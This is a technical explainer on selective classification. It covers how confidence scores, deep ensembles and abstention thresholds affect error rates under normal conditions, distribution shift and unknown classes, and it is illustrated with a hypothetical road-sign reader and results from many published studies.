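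The published definition of the approximation term needs a correction. It compares the probability that the prediction is right with the probability of class 1, which are equal whenever the model predicts class 1. For example, a model might always answer "class 1" on a two-class task where every input has a 40% chance of being in class 1. At 40% coverage, the gap is 60 points, but the published Bayes, approximation and ranking terms add up to only 40. The bound holds if the approximation term measures the model's extra errors compared with the best classifier, as the table describes it.

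The terms also do not divide the gap into separate shares. If every image has exactly one right answer, the gap equals the ranking term. All 1.62 points of the sign reader's gap would then be ranking error, because it answered 150 images wrongly while rejecting 400 that it had classified correctly. A stronger model could still reduce the gap by making fewer errors.

Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of each factor:

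- **Model capacity:** On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car photographs, larger networks had smaller gaps. The same held for Google's language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and reduced the average gap over all coverages from 0.107 to 0.082.
- **Ambiguity:** Gaps were larger on images that people labelled inconsistently. For the smaller Gemma model, the average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. The selection relied on agreement between people and language models, so the noisiest quarter may include questions that are clear but hard.
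- **Ranking:** On three image datasets, temperature scaling lowered the ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, a deep ensemble, reduced it most.
- **Distribution shift:** The gap grew as they distorted CIFAR-10 images more severely. They also found a shift-related gap in a cancer detector that they tested on tissue images from a hospital absent from its training data.

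They also trained a small second network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. During training, this network gained hardly any advantage over the classifier's own confidence on CIFAR-10, but it gained a clear one on CIFAR-100 and the car photographs. The classifier's features therefore contained information about its errors that was missing from the softmax confidence. An engineer can run the same check on a component before accepting its score as the best available.

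### Which scores perform best?

In 2020, Henne and colleagues compared five scores using two measures chosen for safety, the residual error rate and what they call the remaining accuracy rate. The remaining accuracy rate is the share of all inputs on which the component is both certain and right. It is 91% for the sign reader.

The study compared softmax confidence with deep ensembles and three other methods. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, randomly switching off some of its units, and averages the results. Learned confidence adds a second output trained to estimate the network's reliability. Evidential deep learning replaces softmax with an output that also represents how much evidence there is for each class. The test data were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 43-class benchmark of German traffic signs.

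Deep ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, abstention could reduce the residual error rate from almost 12% to 2%, but the remaining accuracy rate would fall to 75%. The component would then answer 77% of the images with a selective risk of 2.6%, and would reject roughly 13 correct predictions for every 10 errors. On the traffic signs, softmax came surprisingly close to learned confidence and dropout, but could not reduce the residual error rate as far. This may be partly because the highest threshold tested was 0.995 and softmax scores are often very close to 1.

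The benchmark also separates calibration from ranking. Learned confidence was badly calibrated because it gave many correct predictions low scores, yet it came second on CIFAR-10. It had an advantage there, because Henne and colleagues ran it on a deep network and mostly used a small one for the other methods. When they ran softmax on the deep network, accuracy hardly changed, but the confidence scores became worse calibrated and less useful for reducing errors.

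Softmax did better in a larger comparison. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested scores, including dropout and learned confidence, from four research fields on familiar images and many kinds of changed ones. Plain softmax confidence performed best overall. They blame inconsistent evaluation for making many published methods seem to beat it.

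Jaeger and colleagues criticize the AUROC because some methods change the classifier as well as the score, and this changes which predictions are wrong. Suppose a modification made the sign reader misread another 500 images, all with very low confidence. The AUROC would rise because these errors are easy to detect, even though the sign reader had become worse. They therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all coverages and also depends on the classifier's accuracy.

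Traub and colleagues later found that the AURC has faults of its own, and proposed the AUGRC, which averages the residual error rate instead. Ten predictions with one error among them show the difference:

| Position of the error, from highest score to lowest | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 5th | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 10th | 0.010 | 0.01 |

If the error has the highest score, the selective risk is 100% when the component answers one input and 50% when it answers two. These values dominate the AURC, even though few engineers would install a component that answers only one input in ten. The AUGRC increases by the same amount for each place the error moves up the ranking.

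*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) instead subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking with the same error rate. This is suitable for comparing scores across networks that differ in accuracy. When choosing between complete components, accuracy should count, as Jaeger and colleagues argue. Once an engineer has fixed the threshold, the relevant figures are the coverage and residual error rate at that threshold, and an average over thresholds cannot replace them.

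### When a higher threshold makes the answers worse

Raising the threshold can lower accuracy among the remaining predictions when it removes a band of scores that is more accurate than the predictions above it. Doku calls such a band an inversion zone. There are no inversion zones if a higher score always means at least as high a chance of being right. A score can fail this condition and still have no inversion zones, because averaging can hide a few misranked inputs.

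An engineer can look for inversion zones by binning labelled data by confidence score. Doku did this for 10,000 hospital stays that a model assigned to 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose through all five bins, from 23.1% to 93.9%. The model was right in 34.8% of cases without abstention and 98.6% at the highest threshold. But only about 90 cases remained at that threshold, so one error more or less would change the result by over a percentage point. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, also found that withholding many predictions gave unstable results in small or unbalanced subsets, although withholding a moderate share often improved performance on the rest.

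Doku's clearest failure comes from a system that predicts film ratings. The score was the number of earlier ratings available for the user or the film, whichever was smaller. Doku measured the typical size of the error in rating points:

| Share of predictions rejected | Error with rating counts as the score | Error with disagreement among five models as the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.027 | 1.024 |
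| 10% | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.035 | 1.001 |

The test ratings came from a later period than the training ratings, and rejecting a quarter of the predictions by rating count left the remaining ones less accurate than the full set. But when the test users were new to the system, rejecting predictions about rarely rated films steadily reduced the error from 1.057 to 1.012. Doku's explanation is that a count measures how much data the system has, which matters for new users, but does not measure changes in an old user's taste.

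Resetting the thresholds on recent data did not help. At 15% rejection, the average error was 1.032 with the updated thresholds and 1.028 with the old ones. New thresholds cannot fix a score that ranks inputs in the wrong order. Doku acknowledges that the evidence for this kind of failure comes mainly from one dataset. In another case, an inversion disappeared when Doku replaced a hand-tuned score with a trained one that used the same inputs.

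### A better average and a worse group

A score can have no inversion zone overall and still have one within a subgroup. The sign reader's 500 night answers included 60 errors. Suppose that it abstained on another 100 night images, and that only 4 of those predictions were wrong:

| Images | Error rate without abstention | Error rate among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 64 / 600 = 10.7% | 60 / 500 = 12.0% |
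| Other | 436 / 9,400 = 4.6% | 90 / 8,750 = 1.03% |
| All | 500 / 10,000 = 5.0% | 150 / 9,250 = 1.62% |

Abstention cut the overall error rate by two thirds but made the remaining answers on night images less reliable, because it removed 96 correct answers there and only 4 wrong ones. Coverage fell to 83% on night images, compared with 93% on the others.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that, in practice, abstaining on low-confidence predictions can widen accuracy gaps between groups. This is easy to miss because average accuracy usually improves. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) links the effect to spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold for most of the training data but mislead the model on some groups. If a network has learned to recognize stop signs partly by their bright red colour, it may misread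 dark ones with high confidence. A confidence threshold leaves these errors in place while removing low-confidence correct answers from the same group.

The model's accuracy on each group without abstention is a strong indicator of how large the disparity will become. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* reports that abstention can work well when these accuracies are equal. One way to bring them closer is group distributionally robust optimization, which trains the model to reduce error on whichever group currently has the highest error. To use it, engineers need to know which groups matter and label the training data by group.

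## What does disagreement among several models add?

When a network misreads a dark stop sign with high confidence, its score does not reveal the error. A second network, trained separately, may read the sign correctly, and their disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. Measuring disagreement, like computing softmax confidence, requires no correct labels.

### Measuring disagreement on one image

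Suppose the five networks in an ensemble classify the same image. The simplest measure of their disagreement is the vote split, which counts how many networks predict each class. It does not account for the confidence of each prediction.

A second measure uses the members' class probabilities. The engineer averages them class by class and computes the entropy of the average:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_i \bar p_i \log_2 \bar p_i.$$

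The entropy is 0 bits when one class has a probability of 1, and 1 bit when two classes have 0.5 each. It is high both when the members contradict each other and when they are all unsure. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, describe a way to separate the two cases. For $M$ members with outputs $p_1, \dots, p_M$,

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + D.$$

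The first term on the right is the mean entropy of the members' outputs. The second, $D$, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is the part due to differences between members, and it is zero when all the outputs are identical.

The two ensembles below have the same average output for opposite reasons:

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities for "stop" and "yield" | all five: 0.60 and 0.40 | three: 0.98 and 0.02; two: 0.03 and 0.97 |
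| Average output | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Vote split | 5 to 0 | 3 to 2 |
| Mean confidence of the members | 0.60 | 0.976 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Mean entropy of the members | 0.97 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Part due to disagreement, $D$ | 0 bits | 0.81 bits |

An engineer would trust ensemble A, whose members are all unsure, if they looked only at the votes, and ensemble B, whose members contradict each other, if they looked only at the members' own confidence. The averaged output has a confidence of 0.60 for both, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects both. Xia and Bouganis (2023, *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*) likewise found that the confidence of the average was better for rejecting wrong predictions than the mean of the members' own confidences.

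Splitting the entropy is more useful for deciding what to do about the uncertainty. It partly separates ambiguity in the image, such as a branch in front of the sign, from missing knowledge that more training data could supply. Researchers often treat the members' own entropy as the ambiguity and $D$ as the missing knowledge, but Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that the members' own entropy also includes uncertainty from knowledge they all lack. If no member of ensemble A has learned to recognize faded stop signs, $D$ is still zero.

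### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularized deep ensembles in 2017. An engineer trains the same network design several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training images. The networks end up with different weights and make partly different errors. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as training and running one.

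In Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, the ensemble members are repeated runs of one trained network with different units switched off. This saves training time and storage, but each prediction still takes many runs, and all the runs use the same underlying weights.

Ensembles that take less compute to train tend to be less diverse. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained language models together at first and then separately. The longer the shared training lasted, the less the finished models disagreed.

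### Could one larger network do as well?

Abe and colleagues argue that a single larger network could provide the same benefit as several smaller ones. On CIFAR-10, they compared four small networks combined with one wider network, using the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. Both scored 0.084 on the usual test images and 0.210 on a newer test set. Their gains over a single small network were also largely on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two sets of gains.

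Averaging the members' outputs always lowers the Brier score, relative to the members' mean score, by exactly the variance of those outputs. If the right answer for ensemble B is "stop", its members have a mean score of 0.753 and their averaged output scores 0.320, so the variance is 0.433. Because these gains resemble those from a larger network, Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement mainly indicates how much a larger network would help.

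They also tested whether disagreement gives a separate warning of unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement was higher on images from new sources, but so was the individual models' own uncertainty. Among images on which the individual models were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and new sources. Disagreement therefore added little to the individual models' uncertainty as a sign that an image was unfamiliar.

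Theory supports these results for random-feature models, a simpler type of model that applies a fixed set of random transformations to the input and learns only how to weight the results. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves that an ensemble of such models performs almost the same as a single model with the same total number of parameters, if each member is large enough to fit all its training data. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) finds that, for a fixed total size, a single large model performs best and ensembles of large members perform nearly as well.

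Results for real networks are more favourable to ensembles. Xia and Bouganis measured coverage at a selective risk of 5% on ImageNet. Pairs of networks did slightly worse than one larger network when little computation was available, and could do better when more was available. They then reduced the cost by running the second network only when the first one's score was close to the abstention threshold. For the network ResNet-50, the results were:

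| | Coverage at 5% risk | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 1.0 times |
| Two networks on every image | 57.5% | 2.0 times |
| Second network only near the threshold | 57.0% | 1.2 times |

Ensembles also compare well with single models in language modelling. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that three models together outperformed the estimated limit of what a single model could achieve by growing larger with the same recipe. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that as total size increases, ensembles become more competitive with a single model of the same total size.

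A larger network can therefore provide the same benefit as an ensemble, but not always with the same amount of compute. An engineer with a fixed computing budget should compare the two on coverage and residual error rate.

### When all the models are wrong

Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Suppose three networks that read road signs are each wrong on 5% of images. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.05³ = 0.0125% of images, or 1 in 8,000. But a sign half hidden behind a branch is hard for every network. If the second network errs on 40% of the first one's errors, and the third on 60% of those shared errors, all three are wrong on 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2% of images, which is 96 times the rate for independent errors.

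Machida measured such overlaps in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*. One group of models combined a neural network with two older kinds of classifier, a random forest and a support vector machine. Another group had three neural networks with different designs. The expected numbers in the table are calculated from the individual error rates.

| Test images | Models | Errors of each | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, measured |
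|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 digits | neural network, random forest, support vector machine | 109, 293, 296 | 0.09 | 66 |
| Belgian traffic signs, 2,520 images | three neural networks | 130, 247, 157 | 0.8 | 64 |

Even quite different algorithms often misclassified the same digits. The random forest misclassified 75% of the digit images that the neural network got wrong, and the support vector machine misclassified 80% of those that both other models got wrong. The measured overlap in errors was about 700 times what would be expected if the errors were independent for the digits, and about 80 times for the traffic signs.

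Abstaining whenever the models disagree still catches many errors. On the traffic signs, all three networks were right on 2,199 images, and on 257 some were right and others wrong. A component that used the most accurate network's answer only when all three agreed would catch at least 66 of that network's 130 errors, an error detection rate of at least 51%. It would also reject 191 of the network's correct answers. Up to 64 errors would remain because all three networks gave the same wrong answer.

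The remaining number could be lower than 64, because three wrong networks may give different wrong answers. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, measured how often pairs of ResNets trained on half of the CIFAR-10 training images chose the same wrong class. Networks with different random starts gave the same wrong answer on 10.5% of test images and different wrong answers on 8.1%. When both were wrong, they therefore agreed 56% of the time, compared with 11% if each had picked one of the nine wrong classes at random. Networks whose weights lay in the same low-error region agreed 81% of the time when both were wrong.

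Majority voting can be worse than using the best model alone. On the digits, the neural network was wrong while both other models were right on 20 images, which a vote would correct. But the network was right while both others were wrong on 104 images. Machida counts every case with at least two wrong models as a system error, which gives 193 errors for the vote and 109 for the neural network alone. A formula that assumes the models err independently predicts only 15 errors for the vote. The count of 193 is somewhat pessimistic, since two models that give different wrong answers do not form a majority.

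Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same specification, and a vote decides between their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Their 1980s experiment used 27 programs, written by students at two universities, that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program passed more than 99% of a million tests, and six never failed. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent.

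About half of the faults they found involved more than one program. For example, several students working separately forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce such shared failures. Members of a deep ensemble have even more in common than these programs, since they usually share their design and training data.

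Shared error may be less of a problem in larger models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide a language model's avoidable loss into a part that averaging across ensemble members removes, which corresponds to disagreement, and a part that the members share, which produces no disagreement at any model size. In the Qwen family, their fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters reduce the disagreement part by about 24% and the shared part by about 47%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a larger fraction of the avoidable loss in larger models, although the exact fraction depends on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable loss.

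### Reliability models with several versions

The failure rate of a two-model system depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, defines the overlap $\alpha$ as the number of shared errors divided by the number of errors of the more accurate model. If that model has an error rate $f$ and the system fails only when both models are wrong, the system's failure probability is $\alpha f$. With $f = 20\%$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, it is 10%, compared with 4% for two independent models that each have a 20% error rate. The calculation assumes fixed error rates and no degraded state.

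Later work adds states. Mendonça, Machida and Völp, in *Enhancing the Reliability of Perception Systems using N-version Programming and Rejuvenation*, and Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, distinguish three for each module:

- **Healthy:** the module has its normal error rate.
- **Compromised:** a fault or an attack has raised the error rate, but the module still answers.
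- **Non-functional:** the module no longer answers.

Wen and colleagues trained three networks on German traffic signs. The networks were wrong on 6.3% of the test images on average, and on 24.0% after a random change to one weight in each network. Before the change, the mean overlap between the networks' errors was 0.37.

The voting rule then turns the module states into an output reliability. With three working modules, the system gives an answer if two agree. With two, both must agree, and otherwise the system skips the decision. With one, it accepts that module's answer. Using a single overlap for all pairs, Wen and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of a wrong output:

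| Working modules | Probability of a wrong output |
|---|---|
| Two healthy | 0.37 × 6.3% = 2.3% |
| One healthy, one compromised | 0.37 × 15.2% = 5.6% |
| Two compromised | 0.37 × 24.0% = 8.9% |
| One healthy | 6.3% |
| One compromised | 24.0% |

Reliability here is 100% minus the probability of a wrong output, so a skipped decision counts as reliable. Two healthy modules have a reliability of 97.7%, but they disagree on at least 7.9% of images. In the terms used for the sign reader, their residual error rate is at most 2.3% and their coverage is at most 92.1%. Whether this is better than a single module depends on how safely the vehicle can operate without an answer.

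The published reliability for three healthy modules, 98.9%, is too high because a misplaced bracket multiplies part of the failure probability by the error rate twice. The formula Wen and colleagues start from gives 94.7%.

Wen and colleagues combine the states by averaging their reliabilities, weighted by the share of time the system spends in each. They assume that a healthy module takes 1,523 seconds on average to become compromised and another 1,523 seconds to stop responding. A restart takes half a second and returns a module to the healthy state. With an additional preventive restart every 300 seconds, the average reliability is 96.7% for two modules and 95.3% for three. Correcting the bracket would lower only the three-module figure, so two modules would still be more reliable, mainly because they skip a decision whenever they disagree.

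Mendonça and colleagues apply the same three states to larger systems. They calculate a reliability of 82.3% for four modules without preventive restarts and 93.5% for six modules with restarts. They attribute the improvement mainly to the restarts, but the two systems also differ in the number of modules and votes required, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of restarting.

Both studies calculate the time spent in each state from assumed failure and repair rates, not from the votes. The system detects a non-functional module by its missing output, but it cannot distinguish a compromised module from a healthy one, so it chooses among the working modules at random for preventive restarts. With Wen and colleagues' figures, two healthy modules would disagree on at least 7.9% of images and two compromised ones on at least 30%, if the overlap stayed the same. The voter does not use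 this difference and only skips the decision when modules disagree.

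## What happens to confidence and abstention when the inputs change?

The experiments described so far mostly used test data that resembled the training data. In use, a component also has to handle fog, dirty lenses, unfamiliar roads and objects that its developers never considered. Abstention can prevent many of the additional errors if the component's confidence falls along with its accuracy, but not if its confidence stays high.

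### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift changes how the inputs look, but the set of classes and the correct class for each input stay the same. For example, if a model that reads road signs was trained on images from clear days, fog makes a stop sign look different from the training images, but the correct class is still "stop sign".

Label shift changes how common each class is, but not how the images within each class look. A car might move from a region where the three kinds of sign are equally common to one where two thirds of the signs are yield signs and each other kind makes up a sixth. If the old class probabilities were right and the new shares are known, Bayes' rule corrects the probabilities exactly by multiplying each one by the new share of its class, dividing by the old share, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For the half-hidden sign, this turns 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17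 into 0.22, 0.70 and 0.08, so the prediction changes from "stop" to "yield".

When an input belongs to a class the component doesn't know, such as a "no entry" sign shown to the sign reader, every answer it can give is wrong, and only abstaining avoids an error. Another name for this change in inputs is semantic shift. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) calls it label shift, but that term has more than one meaning, so it is necessary to check which one a paper is using.

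### Why the old threshold loses its guarantee

Gogulapati (2026) explains in *ShiftGuard* that a limit on selective risk holds only if the labelled images used to calculate it and the later images are independent draws from the same population. After a shift, the threshold still splits the scores at 0.8, but nobody has counted the errors above that threshold under the new conditions.

Under covariate shift, a limit on how much the mix of images changes also limits the damage. Let $w(x)$ be how many times as common the image $x$ is in use as in the test population. With the loss $\ell$ and selection function $g$ from before, the new residual error rate is

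$$E_{\text{new}}[\ell g] = E_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,\ell g] \le w_{\max}\,E_{\text{old}}[\ell g].$$

If no kind of image becomes more than twice as common, the sign reader's residual error rate can at most double, so its upper limit would rise from 1.7% to 3.4%. But if the test population contained no foggy images, $w$ is infinite for them and the formula gives no limit.

The next table continues the invented example. The sign reader keeps its threshold of 0.8 and meets 10,000 images under changed conditions:

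| | Normal conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and correct | 9,100 | 7,700 |
| Certain and wrong | 150 | 1,500 |
| Uncertain and correct | 400 | 300 |
| Uncertain and wrong | 350 | 500 |
| Accuracy without abstention | 95% | 80% |
| Share of abstentions | 7.5% | 8% |
| Selective risk | 1.62% | 16.3% |
| Residual error rate | 1.5% | 15% |
| Error detection rate | 70% | 25% |

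The component makes 1,500 more errors than before, and 1,350 of them have confidence scores of 0.8 or more. The residual error rate is ten times as high, yet the component abstains on only 50 more images. The selective risk is more than eight times the 1.9% limit that the engineers calculated for normal conditions.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues reported a large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They found that temperature scaling works well on familiar data but often fails under even moderate shift, where ensembles stay better calibrated.

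In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer networks on satellite and aerial images. They used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classification layer on top of each, using four datasets. They then corrupted the test images with synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Cloud covered about 20% of the image at the mildest level and all of it at the highest.

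| Test images | Mean accuracy, all encoders | Calibration error, satellite encoders | Calibration error, photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Blur, severity 3 | 66% | 17 points | 7 points |
| Blur, severity 5 | 47% | 33 points | 19 points |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 40 points | 24 points |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 56 points | 39 points |
| Noise, severity 3 | 15% | 69 points | 43 points |
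| Noise, severity 5 | 8% | 74 points | 55 points |

Almost every model became overconfident. Under severity-3 cloud, the calibration error averaged about 35 points across all 16 encoders. If all of that error was overconfidence, the models had a mean confidence of 69% and an accuracy of 34%. The heaviest cloud may leave some images with too little information for any classifier to recognize the scene. That would explain the errors but not the high confidence, because a calibrated model would have given those images low scores.

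Across 16 encoders, the calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to the ranking under severity-3 cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Swin-Tiny, a network trained on photographs, had the largest calibration error on clean images, at 6.4 points, and the smallest under cloud, at 9 points. An engineer who picks the best-calibrated component from clean test results may therefore pick one that is poorly calibrated under cloud.

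Temperature scaling did not help. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, because engineers usually have no labelled images of the conditions a model will face later. Under severity-3 cloud, the average calibration error of the satellite encoders went from 40.0 to 40.3 points, and that of the photograph encoders from 24.1 to 25.1. The error for Swin-Tiny rose by 7 points. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence, which needed to be lower under cloud.

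Ensembles gave mixed results. At severity 3 they reduced the calibration error under cloud for 11 of 15 encoders, but the average reduction over all 15 was only 2.4 points, from an error of more than 30. At severity 5 they increased the error for six encoders. Each ensemble had five classification layers on one shared encoder, so all its members worked from the same features. This is a weaker test than one with separately trained networks, and it doesn't contradict Ovadia and colleagues' earlier finding.

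A third method replaced the classification layer with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the classification rule. It roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points.

### How much does abstention still achieve?

A badly calibrated score can still rank predictions well, so Lehmann and colleagues also measured how much abstention improved accuracy. They rejected the 10% of images with the lowest confidence and compared accuracy on the rest with overall accuracy. The gain shrank towards zero as severity increased. For three satellite encoders under sensor noise, it became slightly negative, meaning the rejected predictions were more accurate than those kept.

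Part of this decline is arithmetic. If accuracy is $a$ and the component rejects 10% of inputs, all of them errors, accuracy rises to $a/0.9$, a gain of $a/9$. Even with a perfect confidence score, the gain would therefore shrink from 9.3 points at 84% accuracy to 3.8 points at 34% and 1.7 points at 15%.

A fairer comparison uses the excess AURC, which is the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the area for a perfect ranking. A score unrelated to correctness has an expected excess of $-a \ln a$, so dividing by this value gives 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a useless one:

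| Test images | Mean accuracy | Measured excess | Excess of a useless score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.26 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 0.51 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 0.71 |

The ratios are approximate because they use accuracies averaged over encoders and datasets. They indicate that the ranking did get worse but was still somewhat useful under moderate cloud. Rabanser and Papernot's results on distorted CIFAR-10 images support the same conclusion.

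The errors that matter most are those that pass a high confidence threshold. Lehmann and colleagues counted the images whose features the corruption had moved by more than the median amount and whose predictions were wrong with a confidence above 0.9. These made up 9.9% of images on average over the 15 pretrained encoders. Only half of the images can move by more than the median, so about one in five of the strongly shifted images produced an error that a threshold of 0.9 would not stop.

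These errors were more common with the satellite encoders, at about 14% of images, than with the photograph encoders, at about 6%. Lehmann and colleagues suggest this is because the satellite encoders' features changed less under corruption, although their accuracy fell just as much. If a cloud hides the scene but the features hardly change, the classification layer receives nearly the same input and its confidence stays about the same. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across encoders, and Panopticon, a satellite encoder built to work with any sensor, is a clear exception. Its features also changed little, yet it produced the fewest of these errors. The two groups of encoders also differ in design, size and training method, so the training images may not be the cause of the difference in error rates.

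The study is also limited by its use of synthetic corruptions, because the same severity level can be a different physical disturbance in each dataset. Its encoders were frozen, and nobody has yet tested whether training the whole network for the task would prevent the overconfidence.

### A video model with fewer frames

Inputs can also lose information without looking unusual. Ortiz (2026) tested this in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, using 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that accepts images, received up to 18 frames of each video in one condition and 6 in the other. It stated its confidence with every answer.

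| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Median stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Error rate without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

After most of the frames were removed, the error rate rose by 3.8 points and mean confidence fell by 2.8. Ortiz concludes from the small drop in confidence that the model cannot detect when it lacks evidence, but confidence should be compared with accuracy, which also changed little. The fixed threshold worked in this test. Selective risk stayed the same and coverage fell, so the residual error rate fell from 6% to 5% of all questions.

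A second measurement supports Ortiz's conclusion better. It used the probabilities that the model assigned to the five answer letters in separate runs with a simpler prompt. When the model received frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while its mean confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. However, the drop in accuracy amounts to just 15 more wrong answers out of 300.

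### Using the margin between raw scores

If softmax confidence ranks shifted inputs badly, an engineer can try a different score. Liang and colleagues propose the margin, the difference between the two highest raw scores. The margin is 2 for the clear stop sign, which has raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, and 0.2 for the half-hidden sign.

Temperature affects how softmax confidence ranks inputs but not how the margin ranks them, because dividing the raw scores by a temperature divides every margin by the same number. Liang and colleagues also prove that as the temperature approaches zero, softmax confidence ranks inputs in the same order as the margin.

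EVA is an image classifier with an accuracy of nearly 89% on ImageNet. On a mixture of ordinary and corrupted ImageNet images, using the margin instead of softmax confidence reduced its AURC, the selective risk averaged over all coverages, from 5.93% to 4.77%. The reduction was much larger among the most confident predictions. When the classifier answered at most 10% of the images, the average selective risk fell from 4.52% to 0.24%.

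Most of that improvement had little to do with the shift. On ordinary ImageNet images alone, the corresponding figures at low coverage were 3.20% and 0.16%, so EVA's highest softmax scores were already unreliable on familiar data. On wildlife camera photographs and Amazon product reviews, the margin and softmax confidence performed about equally well. The experiments compare only how the scores rank predictions, and Liang and colleagues leave the choice of a threshold to future work, so the margin does not restore the guarantee that a shift removes.

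### Rejecting inputs from unknown classes

Out-of-distribution detection, a separate field of research, tries to recognize inputs that do not belong to the training distribution. Xia and Bouganis explain in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* why a better detector, placed in front of a classifier, can make abstention worse. The detector is meant to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but abstention also has to reject wrong predictions on familiar inputs.

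In one example, a classifier trained on 200 ImageNet classes was also given photographs of plants outside those classes. Energy, a score computed from all the classifier's raw scores, was better than softmax confidence at detecting the plant photographs. It did this by scoring misclassified images from the 200 classes more like correctly classified ones, which made it worse for deciding when to abstain.

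Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the best rule for handling both kinds of error. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of rejecting a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of answering an unfamiliar one. A wrong answer on a familiar input costs the remainder, $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$. The component should reject $x$ if

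$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,(1 - p_{\max}(x)) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

The first term is the expected cost of choosing the wrong familiar class, as in Chow's rule. The second contains the ratio of how common such an input is among unfamiliar and familiar inputs. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.3$, the rule amounts to a confidence threshold that varies with the input:

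| Ratio of unfamiliar to familiar | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 |
| 0.1 | 0.883 |
| 0.2 | 0.933 |
| above 1/3 | always reject |

If the sign reader gives a photograph of a cow a confidence of 0.98, a fixed threshold below 0.98 will not reject the photograph. The combined rule will reject it if the component can estimate the ratio.

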